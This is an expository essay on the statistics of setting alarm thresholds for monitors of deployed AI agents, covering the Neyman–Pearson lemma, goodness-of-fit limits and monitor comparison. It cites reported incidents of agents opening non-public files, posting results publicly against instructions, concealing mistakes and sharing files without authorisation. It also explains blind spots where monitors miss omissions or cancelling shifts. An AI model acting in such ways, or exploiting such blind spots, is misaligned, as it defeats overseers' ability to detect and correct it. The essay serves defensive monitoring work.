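# Setting one anomaly threshold for deployed AI agents when the form of misbehaviour is unknown

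## What the threshold decides and what is unknown

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using software tools, such as a browser, a file system or a program that runs code. Organisations that deploy many agents cannot read everything the agents do, so they use software to monitor for anomalies. The monitor compares an agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour and raises an alarm when the difference reaches a fixed limit, the threshold. Choosing the threshold is a problem in statistical hypothesis testing, the theory of deciding between rival explanations of the same data, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed from 1928 onwards. Their theory gives a clear answer when both explanations can be specified in full. The operator of a monitor can usually specify only normal behaviour, using past runs, because nobody has a list of the ways an agent may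 depart from it.

### From a run to an alarm

A run is an agent's work from the instruction to the final result, and it leaves a record. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on checking such records automatically, divides the record into steps. In each step, the agent generates a thought, takes an action and receives an observation.

Raw text of this kind is hard to compare across runs, so the operator measures it. A signal is one measured quantity from a run, such as the rate of tool calls, the share of actions that repeat an earlier action, or the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations). The available signals depend on the operator's access. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) contrasts its own detector, which needs only the metadata and content of tool calls, with an earlier one, MindGuard, which needs the model's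 attention weights and so works only where the operator can observe the model itself. The list of signals can be short. According to the same paper, an earlier detector of silent failures used 16 features of each run.

The monitor then combines all the signals from a run into one number, the score, and raises an alarm if the score is at or above the threshold.

The score covers the whole run, whereas many safety controls judge each action by itself. OpenAI moved away from judging actions separately for a model that works autonomously for long periods, because every step may look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that no one would have approved (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI's replacement monitor reviews the run as it unfolds and can pause it.

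### False alarms and power

The baseline is the distribution of the signals, or of the score, when the agent behaves normally. The null hypothesis is that a given run came from the baseline, and raising an alarm means rejecting it. A deviation is any behaviour that the operator would want flagged and that changes the distribution of the signals.

A monitor can err by raising an alarm on a normal run or by failing to raise one on a deviating run. The probability of an alarm on a normal run is the false-alarm rate $\alpha$, which statisticians also call the size of the test. The probability that a given deviation raises an alarm is the test's power against that deviation.

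The operator can estimate $\alpha$ by running the monitor on normal runs and counting the alarms. At $\alpha = 0.01$, ten thousand normal runs produce about a hundred alarms. Published detectors sometimes have far higher rates. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* cites one, trained by its developers on 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent on benign data. Even one per cent is a lot for a large developer, because it means about ten million alarms per billion normal runs. OpenAI found one of the incidents below in a retrospective review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

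Power is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of all runs, normal and deviating together, that the monitor classifies correctly. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, labelled two sets of 4,275 and 894 runs for failures such as drift, cycles and missing details. They report accuracies of up to 98 per cent for a method that learns from labelled failures and up to 96 per cent for one of a semi-supervised kind, which leans less on labels. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* restates the higher figure as 98 per cent "detection", which sounds like power. Accuracy depends on how common deviations are in the test set. If 2 per cent of the runs deviate, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 98 per cent accurate and has a power of zero. (This is arithmetic, and no description of the data of Pathak and colleagues.)

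### An alternative that nobody has written down

A test's power is its probability of detecting a particular deviation. In testing theory, the alternative is the hypothesis that the operator sets against the null hypothesis. It is simple if it fully specifies the one distribution that the signals will follow if the agent misbehaves, and composite if it is a set of possible distributions.

Simple alternatives are rare even in physics, which has far better theories of its subject than anyone has of agents. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018) gives one of the few realistic examples, a test of whether the newly discovered Higgs-like boson had positive or negative parity, a property with only two possible values. For such a pair of hypotheses, a best test exists at a fixed $\alpha$. If the alternative is composite, power is a function with a value for each deviation in the set.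 If nobody specifies an alternative, only $\alpha$ can be calculated. Cousins concludes that the question of which test is best is then ill-posed, and warns that popular all-purpose tests may have poor power against the alternatives that matter.

He illustrates the difficulty by asking whether three numbers between 0 and 1 came from a random number generator that makes every value in that range equally likely. Someone who suspects clustering will be suspicious if the numbers are close together, while even spacing will look suspicious to someone who thinks a person may have picked them by hand. But under the baseline, in which the generator produced the numbers, every triple is equally probable, so the baseline alone gives no reason to call either triple more extreme. That reason has to come from some idea, however vague, of what might have happened instead.

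An agent's misbehaviour can take many forms, as two incidents from 2026 show. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI reports that another model, instructed to post its results only to Slack, posted them to a public GitHub repository.

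In September, OpenAI announced six reports of unexpected behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) lists among them models that wrote their own instructions into task summaries, concealed mistakes, or uploaded files to the internet in order to cite them, and agents that shared files with one another without authorisation. OpenAI cautions that these are individual instances and not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. The reports add to the list of known deviations, but an operator can't use them to decide how much weight to give each one.

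A description of what an agent did does not determine how its signals changed. An unauthorised upload may show up as one extra outgoing request. A concealed mistake may leave every tool-call count unchanged and alter only a sentence in the final message.

Collecting incidents can make the alternative only partly specific. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures of its long-running model and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. But its earlier evaluations had missed those failures, and the company concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog adds that "unknown unknowns" arise only once models encounter the full range of real-world use. Operators therefore have to set the threshold without a complete list of possible failures.

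### Ordering the runs and drawing the line

Setting up a monitor involves two choices, which people often treat as one and call "setting the threshold". In Cousins's account of how a test works, one first orders all possible observations from least to most extreme, and then picks a cutoff such that a fraction $\alpha$ of observations under the null hypothesis lie beyond it. For an agent monitor, the score determines the order and the threshold is the cutoff.

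Once the score is fixed, the false-alarm budget (the share of normal runs that the operator can afford to have flagged) leaves nothing more to decide about the threshold. Write $S$ for the score and $P_0$ for probability under the baseline. The threshold $t$ is the number that satisfies

$$P_0(S \ge t) = \alpha.$$

This equation doesn't involve any deviation, so an operator who knows nothing about misbehaviour can solve it, given enough normal runs. The power against a particular deviation $d$ is then $P_d(S \ge t)$, with the same $t$, and it depends on how high the score ranks runs of that kind. Not knowing what form the deviation will take therefore matters mainly when choosing the score.

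A threshold's value is meaningful only relative to the score it applies to. If the operator doubles every score, or takes the logarithm of scores that are all positive, and changes the threshold in the same way, exactly the same runs raise alarms. A threshold of 7 is therefore stricter than a threshold of 3 only if both apply to the same score.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) gives examples of two kinds of miss, one caused by the threshold and one by the score itself. Its method, OAT, learns from successful runs and gives every step of a new run an anomaly score. In one failed run, OAT correctly gave high scores to steps 5, 6 and 7, but step 5, the root cause, fell just below the threshold and only step 6 was flagged. A somewhat lower threshold would have caught step 5 but caused more false alarms. In another case, OAT did not give step 1 a high score, because similar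 statements also occur in successful runs before the agent finds another approach. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy there, since it would flag the successful runs as well. The paper proposes more adaptive thresholds for misses like the one at step 5, which seems right, but they can do little for a step that is scored as normal.

Omissions are even harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many detectors look for failures that change the shape of a run, such as by making it loop, whereas an agent that leaves something out produces ordinary text and ordinary tool use. If a behaviour left the distribution of every signal unchanged, the monitor's power to detect it would equal $\alpha$ under any score built from those signals, so the monitor would flag it exactly as often as it flags normal work. Detecting such a behaviour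 more often than that would require a new signal.

The AUROC measures how well a score separates failed runs from normal ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal run, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Structural Baselines* cites work by Advani on agent runs that ended in false success, in which five language models acted as judges under five prompts and no combination exceeded 0.65. When a score ranks runs that poorly, no threshold works well. A high AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold either, because it averages over all possible thresholds and an operator with $\alpha = 0.01$ uses only those at the extreme end.

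### Ten signals and two deviations

Suppose the monitor records ten signals per run. The operator standardises each signal by subtracting its average over normal runs and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if the tool-call rate averages 30 a minute with a standard deviation of 5, a rate of 50 a minute becomes 4. Under the baseline, the ten standardised signals are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This example uses a false-alarm rate of $\alpha = 0.01$; in practice, the rate would depend on how many alarms people can review.

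Suppose misbehaviour can take two forms. A concentrated deviation raises the average of one signal by 4 and leaves the other nine unchanged. A diffuse deviation raises the average of all ten by 1.265. The two shifts are equally large, because the length of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\sqrt{10 \times 1.265^2} \approx 4$. If an operator knew exactly which shift to expect, a score built for that shift would catch it equally often in either case. Any difference in how often a given score catches the two shifts therefore comes from their form.

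Two obvious scores are the sum of the ten signals and the largest signal. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$ under the baseline, so its threshold is $2.326 \times \sqrt{10} = 7.36$, where 2.326 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds one time in a hundred. The threshold for the largest signal is 3.09, which all ten signals stay below in 99 per cent of normal runs.

| Score | Average in normal runs | Average under the concentrated deviation | Average under the diffuse deviation | Threshold at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
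|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten signals | 0 | 4.0 | 12.65 | 7.36 |
| Largest of the ten signals | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.09 |

With the sum, a typical diffuse run lands well above the threshold and a typical concentrated run well below it. With the largest signal they change places. Both monitors have the same false-alarm rate, so a dashboard that tracked only false alarms could not tell them apart. (Individual runs scatter around these averages, and the exact powers depend on that scatter.)

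An operator who keeps the sum would have to lower the threshold from 7.36 to 4 to catch about half of the concentrated deviations. At that threshold, the sum flags about 10 per cent of normal runs, ten times the budget.

Real signals are neither normally distributed nor independent. Counts of tool calls cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail, and several signals will rise together when a task is longer. If every pair of the ten signals had a correlation of only 0.2, the variance of the sum would be 28 instead of 10, and the threshold of 7.36 would flag about 8 per cent of normal runs instead of 1 per cent. The values 7.36 and 3.09 are therefore unsuitable for a real monitor, and an operator has to set the threshold from the scores of actual normal runs.

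The example is still useful because one can calculate everything in it exactly, including the power against each deviation, which is almost never possible with real agents. Correlation alone does not invalidate the geometry. If the signals are jointly normal and the operator knows the correlations, a change of coordinates makes them independent again, though a shift concentrated in the old coordinates may be spread out in the new ones. Long tails are a more serious departure from the example because they make a single large reading weaker evidence that anything is wrong. They change how much a score gains or loses against each deviation, but the underlying conflict remains, because a sum still dilutes a shift in one signal and a maximum still ignores most of a shift spread over ten.

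## Why no test is best against every deviation

The sum of the ten signals suits a diffuse deviation and the largest signal suits a concentrated one, but no score beats both against every deviation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published by Neyman and Pearson in 1933, identifies the most powerful test against any one fully specified deviation and shows that this test is almost unique. The best tests against different deviations usually flag different runs, so a test that is best against one deviation is less powerful than the best test against others.

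### The best test against one known deviation

Suppose the operator could write the deviation down completely. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability density of the signals $x$ under the baseline and $p_1(x)$ their density under the deviation. The likelihood ratio

$$L(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

is how many times more probable the signals are under the deviation than under the baseline. According to the lemma, no test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ has more power than the test that raises an alarm when $L(x) \ge k$, where $k$ is the value that exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of normal runs reach.

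To build the most powerful test against a given deviation, we can divide the space of possible signals into small cells and choose which ones trigger an alarm. Adding a cell to the alarm region raises the false-alarm rate by the cell's probability under the baseline and raises the power by its probability under the deviation. We add the cells with the highest $L$ first, because they give the most power per unit of false alarms, and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches $\alpha$.

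The proof is not much longer. Let $R$ be the set of runs with $L(x) \ge k$, and let $A$ be the alarm region of any rival test that stays within the budget. Runs in both regions contribute equally to both tests, so only the runs in $R$ but not $A$ (written $R \setminus A$) and those in $A$ but not $R$ matter. Because $R$ spends the whole budget, $P_0(R \setminus A) \ge P_0(A \setminus R)$. Every run in $R \setminus A$ has $p_1 \ge k p_0$, and every run in $A \setminus R$ has $p_1 < k p_0$. Therefore

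$$P_1(R \setminus A) \ge k\,P_0(R \setminus A) \ge k\,P_0(A \setminus R) \ge P_1(A \setminus R),$$

and adding the overlap back to both ends gives $P_1(R) \ge P_1(A)$.

A rival test can tie only if all three inequalities in the chain are equalities, which requires that $A$ and $R$ differ only on runs that have probability zero or a likelihood ratio of exactly $k$. For continuous signals like those in the example, the most powerful test is therefore unique for practical purposes, and this rules out a test that is best against every deviation.

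With the ten standardised signals, the best score is easy to find. If the deviation raises the average of signal $i$ by $\mu_i$, then

$$\ln L(x) = \sum_i \mu_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \mu_i^2 .$$

The second term is the same for every run, so ranking runs by $L$ means ranking them by a weighted sum of the signals, with the shifts as weights. An operator who knew that only the third signal would rise, by 4, should use that signal alone, while one who knew that all ten would rise by 1.265 should add them up. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each of these tests detects the deviation it was designed for with probability 0.95, because the shift raises the average score by 4 standard deviations and the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the normal average. No test with that false-alarm rate can detect a shift of length 4 more often.

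### When one test is best against many deviations

A uniformly most powerful test has at least as much power against every deviation in the set as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Given the uniqueness just described, it can exist only if the likelihood-ratio tests for all the deviations flag the same runs.

One test is sometimes best against every deviation under consideration. Suppose a single signal is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and misbehaviour can only raise its mean, by some unknown amount $\theta > 0$. The log-likelihood ratio is then $\ln L(x) = \theta x - \theta^2/2$, which increases with $x$ for every such $\theta$. Flagging the highest values is therefore best whatever the size of the rise, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is always 1.645. The operator does not know the test's power, which depends on $\theta$, but does know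 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more.

The Karlin–Rubin theorem extends this to other distributions. It requires that a single number $\theta$ index the distributions and that they have a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning there is a quantity $T(x)$ such that, whenever $\theta' > \theta$, the likelihood ratio of $\theta'$ to $\theta$ never decreases as $T$ increases. Raising an alarm for large $T$ is then uniformly most powerful for testing $\theta \le \theta_0$ against $\theta > \theta_0$.

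Failed tool calls are a plausible case. Suppose that an agent makes 50 calls per run, that calls fail independently of one another, and that 2 per cent of them fail in normal operation. The number of failures has a monotone likelihood ratio, so a threshold on that number is the best possible test against any increase in the failure rate. (There is a small nuisance. The number of failures is a whole number, so the operator cannot hit $\alpha = 0.01$ exactly: an alarm at four or more failures flags 1.8 per cent of normal runs, and an alarm at five or more flags 0.3 per cent. The theorem reaches exactly 1 per cent by tossing a weighted coin whenever there are four failures, which few operators would care to explain to a reviewer.)

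An operator who watches for one specified change in one direction can have a best test, but generally not if the change can go in more than one direction.

### One signal that can move either way

An agent's rate of tool calls may rise because the agent is stuck in a loop, or fall because it has stopped checking its work. Suppose the standardised rate shifts by $+2$ in the first case and by $-2$ in the second, and let the significance level be $\alpha = 0.05$.

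| Test | Raises an alarm when | Power against $+2$ | Power against $-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tail only | $x \ge 1.645$ | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| Lower tail only | $x \le -1.645$ | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| Both tails equally | $x \ge 1.96$ or $x \le -1.96$ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mostly the upper tail | $x \ge 1.751$ or $x \le -2.326$ | 0.60 | 0.37 |

All four tests flag 5 per cent of normal runs. Only the upper-tail test reaches the maximum power of 0.64 against a rise, and only the lower-tail test reaches it against a fall. These two tests flag different runs, so no uniformly most powerful test exists for this pair of deviations.

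When the rate falls, the upper-tail test flags a run several hundred times less often than it flags a normal one, so a misbehaving agent would look unusually healthy. Requiring an unbiased test, which flags every deviation at least as often as normal behaviour, would rule out the upper-tail test.

The two-sided test has 12 percentage points less power against a rise than a test for a rise alone, but it can also detect a fall. The last row allots four fifths of the 5 per cent false-alarm rate to the upper tail and one fifth to the lower. No row of the table beats another in both columns, and the operator could add a row for every other way of splitting the 5 per cent. Choosing between them depends on whether the operator thinks loops or skipped checks are more likely, or worse, and the false-alarm rate doesn't help to decide that.

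### Three scores on ten signals

With ten signals, the loss can be much larger than 12 points. A deviation may lower a signal as well as raise it, so the three scores compared here ignore the sign of the change: the largest absolute signal, the sum of the squared signals, and the absolute value of the sum of the signals. The false-alarm rate is again 0.01. The table includes the concentrated and diffuse deviations from the earlier example and adds a mixed deviation, also of length 4, which raises five signals by 1.265 and lowers the other five by the same amount.

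| Score | Threshold | Power, concentrated | Power, diffuse | Power, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute signal | 3.29 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of squares | 23.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Absolute sum | 8.15 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Best test for that exact shift | varies | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The entries for the largest absolute signal are easy to check. In 99 per cent of normal runs, all ten signals stay between $-3.29$ and $3.29$. Under the concentrated deviation, one signal's average rises to 4, and that signal exceeds 3.29 with probability 0.76. Under the diffuse deviation, each signal exceeds 3.29 with probability only 0.0215, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is $1 - (1 - 0.0215)^{10} = 0.20$. The sum of the signals has a standard deviation of 3.16, so the concentrated shift of 4 moves it by 1.26 standard deviations, while the threshold for its absolute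 value is 2.58 standard deviations from zero. The diffuse deviation moves the sum by 4 standard deviations.

When the rises and falls in the mixed deviation cancel, the sum still averages exactly zero. The absolute sum then flags 1 per cent of misbehaving runs, the same rate as for normal runs, however large the rises and falls are.

Each score defines a region of runs that count as normal. For the largest absolute signal, this region is a ten-dimensional cube. Its faces are 3.29 from the centre but its corners are 10.4 away, and the diffuse shift moves runs towards a corner. For the sum of squares, the region is a ball with a radius of 4.82. For the absolute value of the sum, it is a slab that extends 2.58 from the centre in the direction in which all signals rise together, and without limit in every direction in which rises and falls cancel. Lowering the threshold shrinks each region without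 changing its shape.

The ball is a reasonable compromise for ten signals, catching 58 per cent of shifts of length 4, whichever signals they involve. But its performance deteriorates as signals are added. The sum of squares catches a shift of the same length 11 per cent of the time with 100 signals and 2.5 per cent of the time with 1,000. An operator who knew the shift would catch it 95 per cent of the time, however many signals there were. Each extra signal adds noise whether or not the deviation affects it, so an equally weighted score of everything the system logs is a poor way to prepare for unexpected deviations.

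### More ways to deviate than any test can cover

So far, a deviation has meant a change in averages, but the distribution of even one signal can change in unlimited ways. For example, it can spread out, grow a second peak, or thin in the middle while its average stays the same. Statisticians use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a batch of values came from a stated distribution, without specifying an alternative. Of the problems studied in classical statistics, this is about the closest to the operator's.

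Janssen (2000) proved the main negative result in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*. The power of any nonparametric goodness-of-fit test is flat on balls of alternatives, except for alternatives from a finite-dimensional subspace. A ball contains all deviations up to some size, whatever their direction. Flat power means that the test is barely more likely to flag these deviations than normal behaviour. The subspace consists of a finite number of independent directions in which the test does well, and the choice of test fixes these directions before any data arrive.

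The theorem is about problems with infinitely many independent ways to deviate. It uses a demanding benchmark, the power of a test built separately for each deviation. It also concerns only deviations so close to the baseline that they are hard to detect even with the right test. It does not rule out a single test that catches large deviations in every direction. If only the averages of ten signals can change, there are ten independent directions, and the sum-of-squares test has some power in all of them.

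A theorem of Janssen's, restated in Sepehri's *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016), limits how sensitive a test can be across many directions at once. For a small deviation of size $t$ in some direction, the power of an unbiased test is roughly $\alpha + c\,t^2/2$, where the curvature $c$ measures how quickly power rises as the deviation grows. The sum of the squared curvatures over all independent directions stays below $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, because the alarm is a yes-or-no variable with a variance of only $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and sensitivity in each direction uses up some of that variance.

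At $\alpha = 0.01$ the total is 0.0198. A two-sided test devoted to a single direction has a curvature of 0.0745 there. No test can have even half that curvature in more than 14 independent directions, no matter how ingenious its design. (The sum of squares of ten signals spreads its sensitivity evenly and has a curvature of 0.016 in each direction, about a fifth of what a devoted test achieves.)

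A test can also aim for the best guaranteed power over all deviations of a given size in $d$ dimensions. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found that the deviation such a test needs to reach a given power grows like $d^{1/4}$. Going from 10 independent directions to 160 therefore roughly doubles the deviation that the operator has to tolerate. This slow growth is somewhat reassuring for an operator with a few dozen signals, but less so for one who wants to cover every possible change in a full transcript.

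Adaptive tests use the data to select which deviations to look for. In the tests that Inglot and Ledwina (1996) analysed in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, a selection rule sets, from the sample, how many components of the departure to include in the score. They proved that these tests match the Neyman–Pearson test in intermediate efficiency for a large set of deviations that shrink towards the baseline as data accumulate, and concluded that the tests, unlike classical ones, really are all-purpose. Janssen disputes the value of this measure. He regards intermediate efficiency as a form of consistency, which means only that a test eventually detects a deviation. He holds that competing tests differ only on deviations that shrink faster and so stay hard to detect, and he finds that no adaptive test is superior overall on those. The two results are compatible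 because they concern different deviations. Adaptive tests are therefore useful to an operator with plenty of data, but none is best against every deviation.

### What simulations of these tests show

Simulations show the same pattern as the theorems about infinitely many dimensions. Sepehri checked whether programs that generate random rotations in 51 dimensions make every rotation equally likely. He tried four tests on three generators that he stopped early, so that their output was not yet uniform. Each test received 200 rotations, and he repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

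One of Sepehri's own tests, built on the eigenvalues of the rotation matrices (numbers that summarise each matrix), outperformed the other three on the first two generators. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, its power was 0.64 against the first generator after 140 steps and 0.93 against the second after 250. Against the third generator, after one step, the eigenvalue test and the two older tests had no power. Only the fourth test, which uses the whole matrix, had any, at 0.17. It had been weaker than the eigenvalue test on the first two generators, so a comparison limited to those two would have made the eigenvalue test seem the clear choice.

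Aslan and Zech (2018), in *Comparison of Different Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, contaminated uniform samples of 100 values in several ways and also found no test that was best for all of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling tests were sensitive to a shift in the average, while Kuiper's and Watson's tests were useful for changes in spread. Jager and Wellner (2007), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Phi-Divergences*, constructed a family of tests that do best against changes in the tails of a distribution. They note that these tests may have no power, in the limit of large samples, against many small changes in the middle. An operator could have the same problem without noticing, because a score tuned to catch rare, extreme runs may miss a slight change in ordinary ones.

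Desgagné, Lafaye de Micheaux and Ouimet (2020), in *A comprehensive empirical power comparison of univariate goodness-of-fit tests*, made perhaps the most thorough comparison of this type, trying 40 tests of one particular distribution against 400 alternatives. They recommended tests separately for five groups of alternatives. They also remark that papers introducing a new test usually recommend it after trying it on a rather limited number of alternatives, and that this raises questions about how the alternatives were chosen. The same suspicion is reasonable towards a new detector of agent failures if its developers chose the failures they tested it on.

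### Comparing monitors instead of scores

An operator may also have to choose between two monitoring systems that record different things. Comparing them on one score would favour whichever system suits that score better. David Blackwell's order avoids this by ranking monitor P above monitor Q only if Q's output could be reproduced from P's output alone by adding noise, using a recipe that is the same whether or not the agent is behaving. Statisticians call this garbling. If P dominates Q in this sense, an operator with P can match the performance of any rule based on Q, so P is at least as good for every decision, at every false-alarm rate and against every deviation.

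A complete log dominates the same log with half its entries deleted. Ten signals dominate any nine of them, because the operator can ignore the tenth. (This does not conflict with the falling power of the sum of squares. Dominance is about the best use of the signals, and an equally weighted score is a bad use of irrelevant ones.)

Many pairs of monitors are not ordered. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical example and applies it to an AI agent that either does its task honestly or deviates in one of two ways, such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) or strategic concealment. Each monitor returns one of two codes per task. The probabilities of the first code are as follows.

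| Agent's behaviour | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First deviation | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second deviation | 0.80 | 0.73 |

P does not dominate Q, even though P's codes move further from the honest 50 per cent under both deviations and standard measures of information favour P in all six comparisons between one behaviour and another. If only the first deviation were possible, one could reproduce Q from P by keeping P's code a third of the time and tossing a fair coin otherwise. If only the second were possible, one would keep the code seven times out of nine. But one has to choose a recipe without knowing which deviation is happening, and no single recipe reproduces Q under both.

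Liu also finds a decision for which Q is better. Suppose that the three behaviours are equally likely, that letting an honest agent continue is worth 2, that auditing a deviating agent is worth 1, and that mistakes are worth nothing. The operator's expected value is $2/3$ after one code from P and $32/45$, or about 0.71, after one code from Q. P does worse because, averaged over the two deviations, it returns the first code half the time, just as it does for an honest agent. A single code from P therefore carries no information about whether the agent is deviating. Q is less sensitive, but its two deviations do not cancel out, and its deviating agents return the first code 57 per cent of the time on average.

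A second example in the paper compares two monitors that try to name the failure. One names the first failure mode with a strength of 0.40 and the second with a strength of 0.80. The other has strengths of 0.39 and 0.10. The second monitor is weaker on both failure modes, but Liu calculates that it is not a garbled version of the first. Comparing detection strengths for each known failure is therefore not enough to show that one monitor makes another redundant.

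This example supports only limited conclusions, because its numbers are constructed rather than drawn from agent logs. Liu proves that P fails to dominate Q however many independent tasks are observed, but this means only that there is always some decision for which Q is better, not that Q is the better choice overall. An agent that kept to one deviation for a hundred tasks would be detectable under P, because P's first code would appear about 20 or 80 times. The example does show that a monitor can be better against each deviation alone without being better when either may occur.

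### The best test in the long run

There is a serious counterpoint to all of this. In 1965 Wassily Hoeffding analysed a test which, in one sense, is optimal against every deviation at once. It applies when each run ends in one of a finite number $k$ of outcomes, for example the category of the last tool that the agent used. Let $q_j$ be the probability of outcome $j$ under the baseline, and let $\hat p_j$ be the fraction of $n$ observed runs that ended in it. The score is

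$$D(\hat p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat p_j \ln \frac{\hat p_j}{q_j},$$

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the observed fractions equal the baseline probabilities and positive otherwise.

Suppose the runs come from a deviation with outcome probabilities $p$. If the operator knew $p$ and used the likelihood ratio, the probability of missing the deviation at a fixed false-alarm rate would shrink roughly like $e^{-nD(q\|p)}$ as $n$ grows, and no test can improve on that exponent. Hoeffding's test achieves the same exponent for every $p$ that differs from the baseline, and the operator doesn't need to know $p$ to use it.

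This guarantee is consistent with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which rules out a universally best test, because an exponential rate is a coarse measure. Two tests have the same rate even if their miss probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand at every sample size. The guarantee also assumes a fixed deviation as the number of runs goes to infinity, whereas Janssen's theorem covers deviations small enough to remain hard to detect with the data at hand.

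In large samples, $2nD(\hat p\|q)$ behaves under the baseline like the sum of $k-1$ squared standard normal variables, so Hoeffding's test is in effect the sum-of-squares test again. To catch a small deviation with probability 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.01$, it needs about twice as many runs as a test designed for that deviation when there are 11 outcomes, and more than four times as many when there are 101. If the operator required ever smaller probabilities of a miss, both tests would need more runs and, by the theorem, the ratio between their run counts would approach 1, but few operators can wait for that many runs.

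The guarantee has almost no force for a single run. If the run ends in outcome $j$, the score reduces to $-\ln q_j$, so the test flags whatever was rare in the past. That may be sensible, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal. If all outcomes were equally common in the past, every run gets the same score, which is the same problem as with Cousins's three random numbers.

A fixed deviation may also be rare. Suppose that one run in a thousand misbehaves, and that misbehaving runs always end in an outcome that 1 per cent of normal runs also reach. The share of runs with that outcome rises from 1 per cent to 1.099 per cent. Even an operator who knew to check that outcome would need about 160,000 runs to detect the increase with probability 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.01$, and by then about 160 runs would have misbehaved. The alarm would indicate only that the batch was abnormal, so the operator would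 still have to find the misbehaving runs.

The other weakness is that there can be too many possible outcomes. If an agent has 20 tools and makes ten calls, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of calls. Almost every sequence in a log would appear only once, so the observed fractions would be poor estimates of the probabilities. Continuous measurements have a similar problem. Sepehri cites a result by Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama suggesting that the sample size has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to detect every deviation at a fixed distance from the baseline. His own sample was 200 rotations from a space with 1,275 dimensions.

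The operator can make the test practical again by sorting runs into, say, a dozen broad outcomes. The guarantee then covers every change in the shares of runs with each outcome, but no other deviation. By choosing the outcomes, the operator therefore also chooses which deviations the test detects well.

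## Using unbiased tests

Although no test is best against every deviation, a best test may exist once some of its competitors are out of the running. The usual restriction is to accept only unbiased tests, which flag every deviation in a given set at least as often as normal runs. If $\beta(d)$ is a test's power against deviation $d$, the requirement is

$$\beta(d) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every } d \text{ in the set.}$$

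Requiring an unbiased test rules out any monitor that is less likely to raise an alarm under some form of misbehaviour than under normal behaviour. For example, a test that raises an alarm only when an agent's tool-call rate is high is biased if misbehaviour can also lower the rate. The same test is unbiased if misbehaviour can only raise the rate, so whether a test is biased depends on which deviations the operator is testing for.

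### Two conditions for two cutoffs

The restriction works best when a single number $\theta$ describes how far the agent has moved from normal. Suppose the density of the signals is

$$p_\theta(x) = p_0(x)\, e^{\theta T(x) - k(\theta)},$$

where $\theta = 0$ is the baseline, $T(x)$ is some quantity computed from the run, and $k(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A positive $\theta$ makes high values of $T$ more common than usual, and a negative $\theta$ makes them rarer. Statisticians call this a one-parameter exponential family. It includes a normal signal whose average shifts and a count of failed tool calls whose failure rate changes.

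If $\theta$ can move either way, a uniformly most powerful unbiased test exists, meaning an unbiased test with at least as much power against every $\theta$ as any other unbiased test of the same size. It raises an alarm when $T \le c_1$ or $T \ge c_2$. Two conditions fix the cutoffs, which *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) states compactly. The false-alarm rate must equal $\alpha$, and

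$$E_0[T \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{alarm}\}] = \alpha\, E_0[T],$$

where $E_0$ is the average over normal runs and $\mathbf{1}\{\text{alarm}\}$ is 1 for a run that raises an alarm and 0 otherwise.

The second condition comes from the slope of the power function at the baseline. Power equals $\alpha$ there and may not drop below $\alpha$ on either side, so it has a minimum at the baseline and its slope is zero. For an exponential family, that slope is the average of $(T - E_0[T]) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{alarm}\}$ over normal runs, and setting it to zero gives the equation above. The average of $T$ among the false alarms must therefore equal its average among all normal runs.

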